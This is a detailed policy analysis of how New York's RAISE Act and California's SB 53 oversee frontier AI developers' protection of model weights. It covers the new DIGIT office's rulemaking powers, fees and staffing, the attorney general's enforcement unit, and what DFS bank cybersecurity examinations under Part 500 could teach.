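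The systems also differ. A state department mostly needs to protect databases, email and public websites, which are much alike from one department to the next. An AI developer keeps its weights on clusters of thousands of specialised chips and runs them with largely self-written software that hundreds of engineers may be changing every day. An assessor has to know where copies of the weights exist while a model is training or answering customers' questions, and which programs can read them there, and a perimeter scan would not show either.

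The centre's work with energy companies has already required it to learn an unfamiliar kind of system. Power stations and water plants run on industrial control equipment that ordinary IT staff seldom see. To learn how to defend it, Cal OES built a laboratory, starting with older equipment donated by a single energy utility. As of the 2025 report, the laboratory was only partly working and covered only the energy sector. Cal OES described no equivalent for AI clusters, and a useful one would be expensive unless a developer lent the centre equipment.

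Experience of helping organisations also does not fully prepare people to examine them. A city that asks for a scan wants the centre to find as many flaws as possible, but a developer whose framework claims strong security has less reason to welcome discoveries, since a false statement can lead to a fine. Cal OES's report gives no example of a thorough assessment of a private company, and the closest it comes is the agency's cooperation with utilities. Cal OES did conclude from its assessments of public bodies that an independent security assessment gives "a more accurate reflection of the department's cybersecurity maturity than self-assessments". This applies equally to AI companies, but under SB 53 the agency relies mostly on what companies write about themselves, although members of the public can also report incidents.

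Cal OES has recruited at least one person who knows the field of AI governance. Michael Chen co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues, published in November 2026. According to a note in the report, Chen did the work at the University of Oxford and is now at Cal OES. The note gives no job title, so it is unclear whether Chen holds one of the two SB 53 positions. The report covers how to implement SB 53, including how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. Someone with that background could tell a careful framework from an evasive one and would know what to ask a developer. Testing the answers would also require a security engineer with access to the company's systems.

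The state can easily lose people like Chen to the companies it oversees. According to the same note, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the report's writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has gone to OpenAI.

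## What can New York's new AI office demand from developers?

When the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to send New York's DIGIT nearly the same documents they already send to Cal OES. Unlike Cal OES, DIGIT can also write rules that require developers to report more. Such a rule could probably require a company to submit a full written account of how it protects its weights, and perhaps some supporting evidence. Courts would probably strike down a rule that let DIGIT's staff enter a company to inspect those protections.

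The act refers only to "an office" inside DFS. Governor Hochul supplied the name in early 2026, when she proposed an office to oversee New York's AI and digital technology laws in general, according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). The act is part of the General Business Law, outside the banking and insurance laws that DFS usually enforces.

### Registration and ownership

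A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT and pay its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, even in part, in New York. A company with engineers in San Francisco and customers in Manhattan would almost certainly have to register. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, EconoTimes reported, and companies have until 1 January to register.

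The statement mostly identifies the company, giving its names, main address, New York offices and three people to contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and often it will have none. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and DIGIT must publish a list of those that have filed. These details come from the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), an online copy of that part of the act.

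The ownership list has some value for security, because a foreign investor with a large stake may learn things about a company that its customers cannot. But developers often keep their weights in other companies' data centres, and the act does not require them to name those companies or say where the weights are.

The main contact must be responsible for "receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other government bodies. So if DIGIT wants to know how many employees can copy a model's weights, it will have a named person to ask, but the act does not explicitly require that person to answer.

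### Charging developers or judging them

Under the act, the state assesses large frontier developers only in the sense of charging them. DFS divides the cost of administering the act among them "in pro rata shares". When Hochul signed the act, her announcement said that the new office would "assess" these developers, which sounds like a promise to judge how safe they are. But the developers make the risk assessments the act mentions, alone or with help from outside experts.

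The only documents DIGIT must review are developers' incident reports. It has no duty to review the frameworks or the internal-use summaries, or to grade a company's security.

But nothing in the act stops DIGIT from judging how well developers protect their weights. From 1 January 2028 it must send an annual report to the governor and legislative leaders. It has to anonymise its information on incidents, as Cal OES does, but it may add "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety" and recommend changes to the act. DIGIT could compare named companies' frameworks in the report and identify those that describe weight security too vaguely for anyone to check, as long as it did not reveal trade secrets or weaken anyone's defences. It could also recommend a wider definition of a critical safety incident.

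### What developers must publish and send

A developer's framework must cover the same ten subjects in New York as in California, and the clause on securing "unreleased model weights" is the same, but New York's introduction to the list is stricter. California asks how a company "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" it, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). A company that writes only that it limits access to authorised staff would struggle to meet that requirement. Since most companies will want one framework for both states, Cal OES may also have more detailed documents to read.

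The improvement is limited because New York lets companies redact on the same grounds as California does. A company could describe in detail who can copy its weights, then redact the number of employees who can. The framework must also explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the measures against it, but the act does not require the company to hire any.

Large developers must send DIGIT the same quarterly summaries of internal-use risk that they send Cal OES, but a company that wants a different schedule needs DIGIT's agreement.

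New York defines a critical safety incident as California does, so the developer that discovers on 1 March that spies have copied its weights does not have to tell New York either. If a patient dies in June in an attack that used the stolen model, the developer must report it to New York within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it could not wait for proof if it strongly suspected that its model was behind the attack. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger and the brief contents of its reports match California's.

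New York's law also works better than California's once a report exists. Both states can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own, but New York requires developers who use one to send DIGIT a copy of each report when they file it. DIGIT may pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). It could send them to Cal OES, which may not be free to share its own reports in return. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argued that states could share the reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. Sharing them would do little for weight security until they include more information about it.

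California does more than New York to protect whistleblowers. New York's amended RAISE Act does not protect employees who report safety problems. An older New York labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and an engineer worried about stolen weights might be able to rely on it. It is much less clear that the law would help an engineer working in another state.

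### What legislators took out

The bill that became the RAISE Act included an annual outside audit and a duty to report even thefts that looked harmless. Its text changed significantly before the Legislature passed it in June 2025, and again in March 2026, after Hochul had signed it.

| | Bill before its last revision (S. 6953-A) | Act as signed, December 2025 | Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
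| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Who may read the unredacted security plan | Homeland security division or attorney general, on request | At least the attorney general, on request | Nobody, unless DIGIT writes a rule |
| Duty to put safeguards in place | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reporting a theft of weights | Within 72 hours, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | The same | Within 72 hours, if it results in death or injury |
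| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |

The earlier bill, as published by the New York State Senate, would have required a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year and give it whatever unredacted material it needed. The auditor would have checked whether the company had a written safety plan and had put it into practice. That plan had to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical" protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", a phrase that would cover a foreign intelligence service. The state could have read the auditor's report with almost nothing redacted.

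Some accounts of the signed act still mention this audit, but it seems to have been dropped before the final vote. The law firm Willkie (2025), summarising the bill soon after it passed, described a yearly review by the developer itself and no audit. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, companies would have sent redacted copies of their plans to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and the attorney general could then have asked for the full text.

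The March 2026 amendment replaced the whole article. The most important loss for weight security is probably the duty to implement "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Hochul signed the act, DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, noted that it was unclear whether this duty would survive the changes she had agreed with legislators. The attorney general could have used the duty to argue that leaving a dangerous model's weights poorly protected was itself illegal. New York's law is now like California's in that poor security is not in itself a violation.

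Hochul had complained that the bill was too vague, which was a fair criticism of this duty. DLA Piper observed that companies would have to guess which safeguards were "appropriate" and which risks "unreasonable". The amendment probably narrowed the reporting of stolen weights for a different reason, since a theft of weights is already a specific event. Hochul wanted New York to match California. A company operating in both states saves money if the definitions are the same, and shared definitions might also influence Congress. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper partner Danny Tobey called the two laws "bicoastal pillars" of a possible de facto federal standard. By matching California, New York also copied the biggest gap in California's law.

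Legislators gave up several firm duties in the amendment, but they also gained a regulator that can add to the ones that remain. The original article had no sections on registration, fees or rulemaking, as the section list in Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* shows.

### Who can punish a developer

DIGIT can fine a company only over registration. After notice and a hearing, it may charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, and it can recover unpaid fees. A company that refused to register for a whole year would owe $365,000 in daily fines, or about 0.07% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

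The attorney general can sue large developers for more serious violations, on the same grounds as in California. The maximum penalty is also $1 million for a first violation, but rises to $3 million for each later one. A company that ignored the registration deadline might face a lawsuit as well as the daily fine, because the disclosure statement is a required document. Smaller developers again face no penalty under the act.

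On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for this work, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. EconoTimes reported that the unit will also enforce other AI safety laws and help other investigators in the office.

This split means the office most likely to notice a problem lacks the tools to investigate it. Suppose DIGIT reads that 40 employees can copy a company's weights, then finds a conference talk in which one of the company's engineers says 200 can. DIGIT can write to the company's contact, but if the reply is unhelpful, its best option is to call ASSET. The attorney general could then demand the access records under a long-standing power, separate from the RAISE Act, to subpoena businesses suspected of repeated or persistent fraud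 or illegality. How well this works will depend on whether DIGIT's staff can tell when a framework looks wrong.

### How far DIGIT's rules could go

DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement the provisions" of the act. If it finds that doing so would promote safety and transparency, it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", according to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026). The clause's examples, which are explicitly not a complete list, include providing information about what happened after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. Reading "consider" to exclude the power to impose requirements, as a developer might, would leave the clause with no effect, and courts avoid such readings.

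DIGIT's safest option is a rule requiring the full framework. Companies already publish the redacted version, so sending the framework to the office would have little point unless that copy contained more. The act lets companies redact the documents they publish but has no provision for redacting what they send to DIGIT in confidence. DIGIT would have to settle how to keep the full text secret, because the act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from the public records law but does not mention frameworks. The records law's own exceptions for trade secrets and computer security would probably cover the frameworks.

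DIGIT could also try to collect evidence about security. A rule might require each large developer to report every three months how many people and automated accounts can read its most capable model's weights, when outside experts last tried to breach its defences, and what they found. Such a rule would still concern reporting, which the clause allows. DIGIT might put the same questions on the registration form, since the disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office". DIGIT itself could then fine a company for a false answer. Developers would object that the form is meant to establish who they are and who owns them, and a court might agree.

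A rule requiring companies to report a confirmed theft of weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, would be riskier. It fits the words of the clause, but legislators replaced the broader duty in the signed act with a narrower one. New York courts are wary of agencies that make policy in the Legislature's place. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down the Public Health Council's smoking rules, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the same question. DIGIT's position would be stronger than the council's, because the RAISE Act expressly invites extra reporting requirements, but a company challenging the rule would still have a serious argument.

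DIGIT could probably require companies to hand over audit reports they already have, but ordering a company to hire an outside auditor would be harder to justify. That order would create a new duty for the company to have its security examined, and the Legislature appears to have considered that duty and dropped it.

Banking law lets DFS examiners inspect banks on site, but the RAISE Act gives DIGIT no equivalent power over AI developers. A clause about reporting and publication is a weak basis for entering a company's offices, and a weaker one for attacking its systems to test its security. DIGIT's staff could do either if the company agreed. Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", as Spangler reported. DIGIT would probably need a new law for that too, because it would be requiring companies to build something.

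State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright proposed such a law, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. It would require independent examiners licensed by the state to evaluate companies' safety practices, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). DIGIT could also limit the computing power that developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The sponsors' decision to write examiners into the statute suggests that they do not expect DIGIT to create them by rule, although they may simply want to avoid a lawsuit.

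The bill would also cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, whatever their revenue. Well-funded start-ups with little revenue could no longer avoid the heavier duties.

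## Who works in New York's AI office, and who pays for it?

New York budgeted $10.4 million for DIGIT in 2026-27, about 17 times what California gave Cal OES for SB 53. The office has had little time to hire staff. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, almost six months into the state's fiscal year and about three months before the RAISE Act takes effect.

### A compliance lawyer in charge

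The hire was Marc Gilman, the deputy director, who will oversee the rollout of the act. Spangler reported that Gilman is a technology lawyer and adjunct professor of compliance at Fordham Law School who used to head compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company. Theta Lake mainly sells software that checks employees' calls, chats and video meetings for breaches of the rules, which has little to do with protecting model weights from spies. Many of its customers are financial firms.

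That background suits document review, but inspecting or testing a company's defences takes an engineer.

The state has not said when DIGIT will have one. The Legislature's budget report, Spangler's account of Gilman's appointment and press coverage of the registration portal do not mention a director, a planned headcount or a post for a security engineer. The office had no full-time employees until September, so DFS staff presumably did the early work alongside their other jobs. In testimony for the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, Asrow (2026), the department's acting superintendent, described DIGIT as a "stand-alone office supported by DFS". It can probably use the department's lawyers and recruiters, then, and perhaps its cybersecurity examiners.

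DFS has built specialist teams before, though not quickly. In 2022 it gained authority over pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription-drug plans for insurers. By February 2025 it had hired more than 25 experts for the new team, written three sets of regulations, registered and licensed all of these companies in the state, and begun examining them (Harris 2025, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*). At that pace DIGIT would have about 25 people in 2029.

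Hiring might move faster if the department made it a priority. Asrow said that DFS had increased the headcount of its insurance fraud bureau by 28% in six months. The department's virtual currency team, which Harris put at more than 60 people, includes specialists in blockchain technology, so DFS can recruit technical people whom private companies also want. But both superintendents were defending their budgets to legislators and had reason to describe their hiring favourably. The virtual currency team could also draw on many people who had worked on fraud or money laundering at banks, whereas specialists in securing AI computing clusters are far scarcer.

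### What $10.4 million could buy

Hochul had asked for $21.2 million, and legislators cut the request by about half. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) records the cut but does not explain it. One likely reason is that legislators also dropped Hochul's plan to regulate data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. The brokers would have registered with DFS, according to the Business Council of New York State's *FY 2027 One House Budget Summary* (2026). If DIGIT was to run that register, it now needs fewer people, so the cut may be weak evidence of how legislators view the RAISE Act.

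DIGIT's $10.4 million is about 2% of the department's operating budget. PEF's *Department of Financial Services* (2025), a union's summary of the governor's budget proposal for the previous year, lists a DFS workforce of 1,441 and $471 million for operations. That is about $327,000 per employee, including offices, computers and contracts. At that rate, DIGIT's money would pay for roughly 32 people for a full year. Some of them would work on other subjects, because Asrow told legislators that DIGIT would be a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance".

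Even so, the office could afford a security team of four or five engineers. Ten engineers at twice the department's average cost would take about $6.5 million, or 63% of the budget, leaving too little for DIGIT's other work. Salaries are a bigger obstacle. DFS spent an average of about $158,000 per employee on pay, and an experienced security engineer can earn several times that at an AI company. DIGIT could get around this by hiring contractors, as the rest of DFS does. The department was using the equivalent of about 95 full-time consultants, according to PEF.

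DIGIT may get some help from a state university. On 10 November Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at SUNY Binghamton. The centre will evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' frameworks. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding. Capital funding normally pays for buildings and equipment, so it is unclear how much of the money could go on researchers' salaries.

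Governor Hochul's budget request for 2027-28 is due early in 2027. It will probably be the first since the RAISE Act took effect, and it will show whether she wants to restore the money that legislators cut.

### How the fee works

DFS is already funded by charges to the companies it regulates. Harris told legislators that the department receives no money from the state's General Fund. The RAISE Act similarly requires large frontier developers to cover "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act. Indirect costs would include a share of the department's spending on rent and its personnel office.

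The act requires developers to pay "in pro rata shares", but it does not specify in proportion to what. The New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022), an online copy of the section that funds DFS, divides the cost of insurance regulation in proportion to the premiums each insurer collects in New York. The superintendent may choose whatever proportions are "just and reasonable" for banks and virtual currency firms. Pharmacy benefit managers pay on the same basis, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 2914*. DFS has a separate regulation on what banks pay and will probably need a similar one for developers.

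DIGIT's choice of formula could change a company's bill as much as a hundredfold. The example below assumes that DIGIT spends its whole $10.4 million on the RAISE Act and that five large developers register. The revenues are invented and include those of affiliates, as the act's $500 million threshold does.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Fee, if all pay equally | Fee, in proportion to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
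| A | $400 billion | $2.08 million | $8.32 million |
| B | $60 billion | $2.08 million | $1.25 million |
| C | $30 billion | $2.08 million | $624,000 |
| D | $9 billion | $2.08 million | $187,000 |
| E | $1 billion | $2.08 million | $21,000 |

Equal shares would cost E about 0.2% of its revenue every year, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation of the act. Shares based on revenue would make A pay 80% of the total. If A earned most of its money from advertising, it would object that its share was based mostly on a business that has little to do with frontier AI. DFS could answer both complaints by counting only revenue from AI models, or only revenue earned in New York, as it does with insurers' premiums. But it would then have to check figures that companies calculate for themselves.

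Insurers, banks and virtual currency firms pay an estimated bill in quarterly instalments, and the department settles the difference once it knows its actual costs. The department could easily bill developers the same way.

When DFS examines an insurer or a virtual currency firm, that company normally bears the cost, including the examiners' pay. The RAISE Act contains no such charge for developers because it gives DIGIT no power to examine anyone. If a developer voluntarily let DIGIT inspect its defences, the office would have to spread the cost among all the developers. The others could refuse to pay, arguing that a voluntary inspection was not part of "administering the obligations" in the act.

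Developers have probably paid for little or none of DIGIT's work so far. The fee provision takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the fiscal year ends on 31 March, so developers may cover only about three months of this fiscal year's costs, unless DFS also bills them for setting up the office. The law that funds DFS assigns any cost without a designated payer to insurers, banks and virtual currency firms. If DFS followed that law, those firms have been paying to set up DIGIT. They may also pay for any work DIGIT does outside the RAISE Act.

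### Depending on a few companies

The act does not cap the fee, so in principle the fee could pay for a much stronger office. If legislators had approved the full $21.2 million, each of the five developers would have owed $4.24 million, assuming equal shares. Adding a $6.5 million team of ten security engineers to the present budget would cost each developer another $1.3 million, and companies of this size could afford either amount.

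The fee gives New York an advantage over California, where the two SB 53 positions at Cal OES are funded from the same tax revenue as prisons and courts. In a recession, a New York governor would save taxpayers nothing by cutting DIGIT's staff. But DIGIT still needs legislators' support to pay for more engineers, because DFS can spend only what the state budget allows. Legislators halved DIGIT's request even though they had already passed the fee.

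DIGIT's income is also less stable than the rest of the department's. DFS regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions, according to Harris, and if one of average size closed, the others' bills would hardly change. Perhaps five to ten companies will pay for DIGIT. If A stopped offering its models in New York, equal shares for the remaining four would rise from $2.08 million to $2.6 million. If DFS charged by revenue instead, A's departure would increase their bills fivefold, and B would owe $6.24 million instead of $1.25 million. The March amendment helped keep the group small by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing, a change described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would widen the group again by including well-funded start-ups, though companies with little revenue would be poor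 sources of income.

Because so few developers pay for the office, each has a strong interest in keeping its budget small. A developer facing an $8 million bill can send its own lobbyists to Albany, the state capital, instead of relying on a trade association. It could also sue over the formula, which is more likely because "pro rata" is undefined. DFS might then have to run the office for months without the disputed money.

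The risk that DIGIT will go easy on the companies that fund it is smaller than the number of payers suggests. The fee is compulsory and based on the office's costs, so a developer cannot use it to reward leniency or punish hard questions. A developer also cannot choose another regulator, whereas a bank that dislikes DFS can apply for a federal charter. Its only way out is to stop developing, deploying and operating its models in New York, which would cost it far more than the fee. The bigger threat to DIGIT's income is that Congress could pass a law overriding the RAISE Act. DFS would then probably lose the power to charge developers, along with the duties the fee pays for, and would have to reassign the staff or let them go. Engineers with good offers from AI companies may consider that risk.

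### The attorney general's unit

Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November that New York was also hiring for ASSET, the unit that will enforce the RAISE Act, EconoTimes reported. Published accounts of the announcement do not give staff numbers or a budget. The announcement left the unit about six weeks to prepare before the act takes effect.

Developers' fees probably won't pay for the attorney general's unit. DFS collects them to cover the cost of "administering" the act. A broad reading of that word might include lawsuits, but the more natural reading covers only DIGIT's work. If so, the unit depends on the attorney general's ordinary budget. It would then be financially separate from the companies it may sue, but would have to compete with the office's other work for money.

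The New York attorney general's AI unit will cover much more than frontier AI. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that its work will include consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. The unit will help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that could harm children, and on the distribution of intimate images, including ones made with AI. It will also draft policy proposals.

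These other duties could easily take up most of the unit's time. When a chatbot harms a child, a parent may complain, journalists may write about it, and prosecutors have a victim to put before a court. But nobody outside a company is likely to know if it has exaggerated the protection of its model weights. The unit will therefore depend heavily on DIGIT to bring it such cases, and DIGIT will depend on what developers choose to write.

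An employee could supply information that both offices lack. In mid-September James's office issued an alert about a whistleblower portal for technology workers who know of dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, Spangler reported. An engineer who knew that a company's framework understated how many people could copy its weights could report this through the portal, giving the attorney general grounds to subpoena the access records. But the RAISE Act does not protect that engineer from being fired, and ASSET would still need a staff member or outside expert who could read the records and tell whether the engineer was right.

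## Does New York's experience of regulating banks' cybersecurity help?

DFS has far more experience than Cal OES judging how private companies protect sensitive information. Since 2017 it has set cybersecurity rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms, and its examiners visit them to check compliance. Much of that experience would be useful with AI developers. But DFS's right to examine a bank comes with the bank's licence, and an AI developer doesn't need one.

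### What DFS requires of a bank

New York's cybersecurity rules for banks are in 23 NYCRR Part 500, or Part 500 for short. They were the first of their kind in the country and became a model for others, including a federal rule for non-bank lenders, according to the New York Department of Financial Services' *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024).

Part 500 requires a firm to assess its cyber risks, then build a security programme to address them. It also sets minimum precautions. Staff must log in with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The firm must give people access only to the data their jobs require, review those permissions every year, and have qualified testers attack its systems annually. A bank that told DFS only 40 employees could read a sensitive file would have to check the list each year and show DFS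 the evidence on request. Neither California nor New York requires an AI developer to do any of this for model weights.

The largest firms must also arrange independent audits of their programmes, though their own internal auditors may do the work.

By 15 April each year, a firm must either certify that it materially complied with Part 500 or admit that it did not. Its highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign, according to ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance*. A firm has 72 hours to notify DFS of a serious incident. If it pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours and explain why it paid within 30 days, according to the law firm Cullen and Dykman's *New York State Cybersecurity Regulation Expanded to Include New Requirements*.

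DFS strengthened Part 500 in November 2023 and phased in the changes over two years. The dates below come from Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NYDFS 23 NYCRR Part 500 (2023 Amendment) Full Compliance Gap Assessment Workbook* (2026), a consultancy's guide for regulated firms. The last column gives a question an examiner could ask an AI developer if the same requirement applied to its weights.

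| In force from | What DFS added | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Wider incident notices and reports of ransom payments | Has anyone copied the weights? |
| April 2024 | Updated policies, including on suppliers, and management of software flaws | Which data-centre companies hold the weights? |
| November 2024 | More oversight by the board, stricter encryption, tested recovery plans | Who holds the keys to the encrypted weights? |
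| May 2025 | Automated scans for flaws, tighter control of powerful accounts, more monitoring | Which accounts could grant themselves access? |
| November 2025 | MFA for everyone on every system, and formal inventories of equipment and software | Where is every copy of the weights? |

### The people who check

DFS created its Cybersecurity Division in 2019, two years after it adopted the regulation. The department's published staff total does not show how many people work in the division.

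Two New York Department of Financial Services job notices describe some of the work. One is for a manager who schedules examinations in coordination with federal and other state regulators, reviews the plan for each visit and the examiners' findings, approves the company's rating, and discusses serious weaknesses with its executives. The other is for a deputy superintendent who leads the analysis of threats and incidents.

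The division also has to decide which incidents deserve attention. In an early memorandum, the New York Department of Financial Services reported that firms had sent it about 1,000 notices. Investigators reviewed them and consulted the examination teams about what to do next. DIGIT will probably receive far fewer incident reports, because the RAISE Act defines incidents narrowly and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

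### How DFS caught a mortgage lender

On 19 November 2026 DFS announced a $2 million fine for Rocket Mortgage, the country's largest mortgage lender. *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) describes the case based on the consent order, which records the settlement.

Between December 2019 and August 2021, outsiders used email scams to get into Rocket employees' accounts six times. In three cases a software migration had left the accounts without MFA. In the other three MFA was working, but the employees approved the attacker's login request. Rocket reported none of these incidents to DFS, which learned of them only when its examiners visited the company in October 2021. An examiner could find such an omission without hacking skills by comparing the company's internal list of incidents with the notices in DFS's files.

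DFS charged Rocket with reporting incidents late, failing to use MFA or an equally secure alternative, and having no policy for disposing of customer data it no longer needed. Seven notices were late, some by more than a year, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026).

On the same day, DFS fined Mr. Cooper, a rival that Rocket had since bought, $4.75 million. The investigation followed a breach, reported by Mr. Cooper in November 2023, that exposed the data of 14.7 million current and former customers. Hackers had phoned the company's IT help desk, pretended to be employees and obtained temporary passwords. DFS also found that Mr. Cooper had gone almost four years without completing a comprehensive risk assessment, which the rest of a firm's programme is supposed to depend on. DFS could have demanded the assessment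 at any time, but seems to have learned it was missing only after the breach.

Most of the other recent cases also began with an attack. DFS fined Order Express, a money transmitter, $250,000 in August 2026 after ransomware encrypted just over half of its servers, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). The company's own notice prompted the investigation, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026). *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that eight car insurers paid a combined $19 million after attackers collected driver's licence numbers through their online quotation tools. An earlier settlement with Residential Mortgage Services instead followed a routine examination, according to Alston & Bird's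 *NYDFS Reports Major Cybersecurity Settlement*.

Published cases probably understate what examinations achieve. DFS keeps its dealings with individual firms confidential, so outsiders don't hear about weaknesses that a bank fixes after an examination. The cases also show that punishment comes slowly. Rocket paid its fine five years after the examination, and Order Express paid nearly four years after the attack. An AI model's weights might be worth little to a thief by then.

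### Which habits would carry over

If DFS could send the Rocket examiners to the developer that found traces of spies on 1 March, the examiners would ask for its internal list of security incidents and see the theft there. They would also ask how the intruders got in and whether anyone had closed that route. A RAISE Act incident report need not include either answer.

Part 500's reporting rule would also work better than the RAISE Act's, though both set a 72-hour deadline. A bank must report an incident, even if nobody is injured, when it is reasonably likely to materially harm a material part of the bank's operations or when the bank must report it to another government body. A theft of weights might still not qualify, since spies can copy a file without disrupting the company's operations, but the company would find it much harder to justify not reporting it. If an AI developer had the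 same six email break-ins as Rocket, the RAISE Act would not require it to report any of them.

DFS's examiners are used to handling confidential information. A bank's examination file describes the weaknesses most useful to a thief, and the findings from an AI developer would be just as sensitive. But the laws that protect those files are banking, insurance and financial services laws, so DIGIT would have to make sure that equivalent protection applied before it collected similar information from AI developers.

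The most useful practice to copy may be punishing false certifications. Healthplex, a company that DFS regulates, certified full compliance for every year from 2018 to 2022 despite gaps in its security. It discovered a breach in November 2021 but did not tell DFS until April 2022. DFS cited both the late notice and the certifications, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*.

The RAISE Act prohibits materially false statements about compliance with a framework, but it excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who believed that only 40 employees could copy the weights, when 200 could, might use that defence. Part 500 makes honest mistakes less likely, because a firm must base its certification on evidence and keep that evidence for five years. DIGIT might be able to require a similar signed statement from developers under its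 power to add reporting requirements.

### What bank examiners have not had to learn

Bank examiners check a firm against a written standard. For example, Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication, and an examiner can verify that the firm uses it. New York has no equivalent standard for protecting model weights, so an examiner at an AI developer could only compare the company's practices with the company's own framework. If that framework is modest, even a careful examiner could confirm compliance without showing that the weights are well protected.

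AI developers also use different technology from banks. Bank examiners spend much of their time on customer records, email and payment systems. Like the analysts at Cal-CSIC, they have had little reason to study AI clusters. MFA for every employee would not secure the automated accounts that run training jobs, which can read the weights without anyone logging in.

A spy on the staff also differs from the dishonest employee a bank usually worries about. Part 500 requires firms to monitor what authorised users do, which can catch a clerk who downloads thousands of customer files. But an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service may have a legitimate reason to open the weights every day and could spend months looking for a moment when copying them would look normal.

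DFS's public cases mostly involve criminals who used simple methods, such as a scam email or a phone call to the help desk. The department has some experience with state attackers, having published a report in 2021 on how the firms it regulates responded to the SolarWinds attack. But those firms were finding and removing malicious code that others had already discovered. Judging in advance whether a company could keep state attackers out is much harder.

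The basics are still worth checking. A foreign intelligence service would trick a help desk over the phone if that worked, so an AI developer with a careless help desk has a serious problem however strong its other defenses are. A DFS examiner would be good at finding the easy routes to the weights, but finding none would be little evidence that the difficult ones are closed.

### AI models as a threat to banks

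DFS has already paid attention to frontier AI, but as a cyber threat to the firms it regulates. On 21 May 2026 it sent those firms two letters, one of them an advisory to security chiefs about models that speed up the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). The advisory followed a preview of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find flaws had alarmed banks, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

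The companion letter listed measures for reducing the number of exposed systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them (Greenberg Traurig, *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*). DFS also told firms that the launch of a powerful new model could be a reason to update their risk assessments (Law360, *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*). The advisory was narrower than DFS's general AI guidance of October 2024, according to the law firm Sidley (*New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance*).

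The letters are about defending banks, and DFS could write them without learning how an AI developer stores its weights. But defending banks gives the department a good reason to care about weight security, because a thief who steals a model that is good at hacking can use it against New York's banks.

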